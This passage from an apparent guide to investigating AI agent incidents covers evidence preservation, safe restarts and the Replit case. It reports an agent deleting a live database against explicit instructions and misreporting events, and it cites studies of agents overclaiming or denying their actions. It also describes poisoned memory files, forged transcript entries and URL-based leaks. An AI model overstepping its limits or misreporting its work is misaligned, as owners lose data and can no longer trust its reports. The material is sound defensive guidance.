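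If the agent is going to run again, its own files are the most important thing to check. OpenClaw loads its operating instructions and long-term memories from text files that the agent can edit. If an attacker's instruction has reached one of those files, the agent will read it again after a restart, even if the owner has changed its passwords. Dehghantanha lists writable memory as one way for an attacker to keep a hold on an agent. The owner should compare the files with a backup from before the incident, or start with new ones.

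### What to save before it disappears

Some of these checks change the evidence, and so does cleaning up. AI Investigations advises saving evidence in the order it will disappear, starting with the live conversation and ending with what people remember.

| Record | When it may disappear |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including any reasoning the product displays | When the process ends, or when someone deletes the task |
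| The action log, with the agent's memory and settings files | When the agent runs again, or during a clean-up |
| The AI provider's copy of the conversation | Often within about 30 days |
| Card records, including pending and declined purchases | When a pending purchase settles or drops off the list |
| Shopping carts, order pages and deleted mail | From a few hours to about a month |
| The time of each containment step | As soon as the owner forgets it |

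The action log is the most useful record because the software around the model records each action as it happens. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends keeping the prompts, the outside text the agent read, and the exact versions of the model and its tools. It is easy to forget to record the versions, and the provider may update the model within weeks.

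Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, but had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. An owner who may need the provider's copy should write to the provider the same day, identify the account and the hours involved, and ask it to keep the records.

Recording times helps the owner tell a failed step from a slow one. Suppose the owner froze the card at 14:13 and a $131 charge posts two days later. If the bank approved the charge at 14:12, the freeze worked and the shop collected the money later, but an approval at 14:20 means the charge got past the freeze. The owner can only tell which happened if they noted when the freeze began.

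The saved files may contain passwords and card numbers, so they should be stored on a device the agent can't read. A company expecting a dispute should also record a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents), though most households can skip this step.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people make software by describing it. According to SaaStr, a community Lemkin runs for people in the software business, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission.

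The agent's first report was misleading. According to Hackaday (2025), it told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that something must have happened since the last login. It later admitted breaking the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes, so the agent's confession isn't the only evidence of the deletion.

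The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." His posts appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, had correctly said all along that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject, which would explain the mistake without any intent to deceive. Hackaday was still reporting on 23 July, after the correction, that Replit had no rollback.

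Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. An owner in the same position should look up data recovery in the provider's help pages, or ask its support staff, before giving up on the data or letting the agent attempt a repair.

The guide also warned that a rollback discards the conversation with the agent, so the owner should export it first. After the rollback, it is worth opening a few restored records and comparing the total number with an earlier count. Lemkin said the same agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so a full table did not prove that the real data was back.

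### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Replit's agent also said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, which nobody can check against a log. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations of those outputs are unlikely to be real introspection. When an owner asks why the agent did something, the model writes a plausible answer from the text in its context, much as it would for someone else's transcript.

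Models also make mistakes about what they did, which is easier to check. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything, and the files were short enough for the models to read in full. The study tested file review rather than shopping, but an agent that reports "I checked all your accounts and found nothing else" is making the same kind of claim.

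Even an accurate report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 real coding sessions, in which the agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to be short, but it is more troubling that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. This matters to an owner investigating an incident, because the agent has usually strayed from its plan in the session under review.

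Agents also sometimes deny outright that something happened. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents reported that planted code had not run when independent records showed that it had. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of complaints on Reddit, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating its own actions. People post when something goes wrong, so that figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

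The agent's statements are still useful as leads. If it mentions an order at a second shop, the owner should check there, but the owner should look for other orders even if the agent says there were none. Reasoning that the product recorded before an action is somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision.

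AI Investigations advises against asking the agent for its reasons until the records are safe, because the answer becomes part of the transcript and affects how the owner remembers the incident. Pressing the agent to confess its mistakes is also a bad idea, as Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model*. Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to Replit, but such a letter is very weak evidence because the owner has told the model what to write.

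### Finding a cause that fits the records

An owner who wants to use the agent again needs an explanation of its misbehaviour that the records support. AI Investigations suggests keeping five possible explanations open and asking what evidence would distinguish them. The last column lists the changes that follow from each cause.

| Possible cause | What the records should contain | What to change before a restart |
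|---|---|---|
| A malfunction | Error messages, or a point where an instruction dropped out | Enforce the instruction through a limit or permission |
| Planted instructions | Hostile text the agent read just before it changed course | Keep private accounts away from untrusted pages and mail |
| Pursuing a goal in an unacceptable way | Several steps towards something nobody requested | Remove the access that made those steps possible |
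| The owner's mistake | An ambiguous request, or wider permissions than intended | Rewrite the task and narrow the permissions |
| A false report | Signs that a person, or another program, did it | Deal with the real source |

More than one explanation may apply. A good one accounts for the details and predicts something the owner hasn't looked at yet. Suppose the agent ordered six pairs of shoes. "The shop's page showed an error after each successful payment, so the agent tried again" predicts six error pages in the log, each just after an approval on the card. If they are there, the owner has probably found the cause. "It got confused" is less useful because it would fit almost anything.

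Repeating the task with fake data can help, but a good result is only mildly reassuring. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a toy inbox before it deleted mail from her real one.

The repair should change what the agent *can* do. SaaStr says Lemkin gave Replit's agent eleven warnings in capital letters, without effect. Replit eventually fixed the problem by separating the databases. Its documentation now says a published app uses one database and the editor, where the agent works, uses another, so changes made during development don't directly alter live data.

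### Conditions for restarting

With a cause found and repaired, the owner should restart the agent only when all of these are in place:

1. **New credentials and a new conversation.** The old conversation may still contain a planted instruction. *Ring-0 by Default* found that agents trusted whatever they restored on resuming: a forged entry in the transcript loaded as if the user had written it. The permission setting didn't carry over either, so the owner should check it before giving the agent any work.
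2. **A vault used only by this agent**, containing only the logins the task needs. If one leaks, the owner knows which passwords to change.
3. **A card used only by this agent, with a low limit.** For a $131 pair of shoes, $150 is enough. Stripe also lets businesses restrict a card to certain kinds of shop, so a travel agent's card could work only for airlines and hotels. For payments from a bank account, an identity-company executive quoted by Kiplinger suggests a separate account with a small balance and instant alerts.
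4. **Approval for every payment**, on a device the agent can't use. A business that issues its own cards through Stripe has to ask for this approval before checkout, because Stripe's two-second check at the time of purchase is too short for a person.
5. **A stop control that works from a phone, and that the owner has tried.**

To test the stop control, the owner can give the agent a long, harmless job, such as comparing 200 shoe reviews, then turn off the phone's Wi-Fi and stop the agent over mobile data. New log entries should stop appearing, and any helpers should stop running. Restarting the computer will show whether the job starts again, because some software resumes interrupted work. The test is worth repeating after a major update, because stop commands and restart rules change between versions.

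For the first few tasks, the owner should compare the agent's report with its log and the card's record. The owner can wait until all three match before giving the agent access to email or a second shop.

### If no cause turns up

Sometimes the owner can't tell why the agent misbehaved, because the log is missing or two explanations fit equally well. New passwords and a lower spending limit would reduce the damage next time, but the owner would have no reason to think the behaviour had stopped. The sensible choices are to give the agent read-only access or to retire it.

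Read-only use suits an agent that is still helpful when it can't act. For example, it could compare prices and suggest a pair of shoes for the owner to buy. The service has to enforce the restriction, such as by letting a connected app view a calendar but not edit it. Telling the agent not to buy anything isn't enough. Giving it a logged-in browser doesn't restrict it either, because it can usually do whatever the owner can do there.

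An agent with read-only access can still leak private messages if it can open web pages, because it can put the text of the messages in a web address, which whoever runs the site can see. An agent that can read email can also see password reset links. If the owner can't rule out planted instructions, the agent should therefore be able to read only public web pages and files that a stranger could see without harm, and not email or bank accounts.

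Retiring the agent is better than restarting it if it is useless without the power to buy, send or delete, or if the service offers no real read-only permission. Retiring it is also better if it ignored a working stop control, or if the same unexplained behaviour happens twice. The owner should disconnect the agent from every service before uninstalling it, because uninstalling can leave its access in place. The owner should also keep the saved records until all refunds and disputes are settled.
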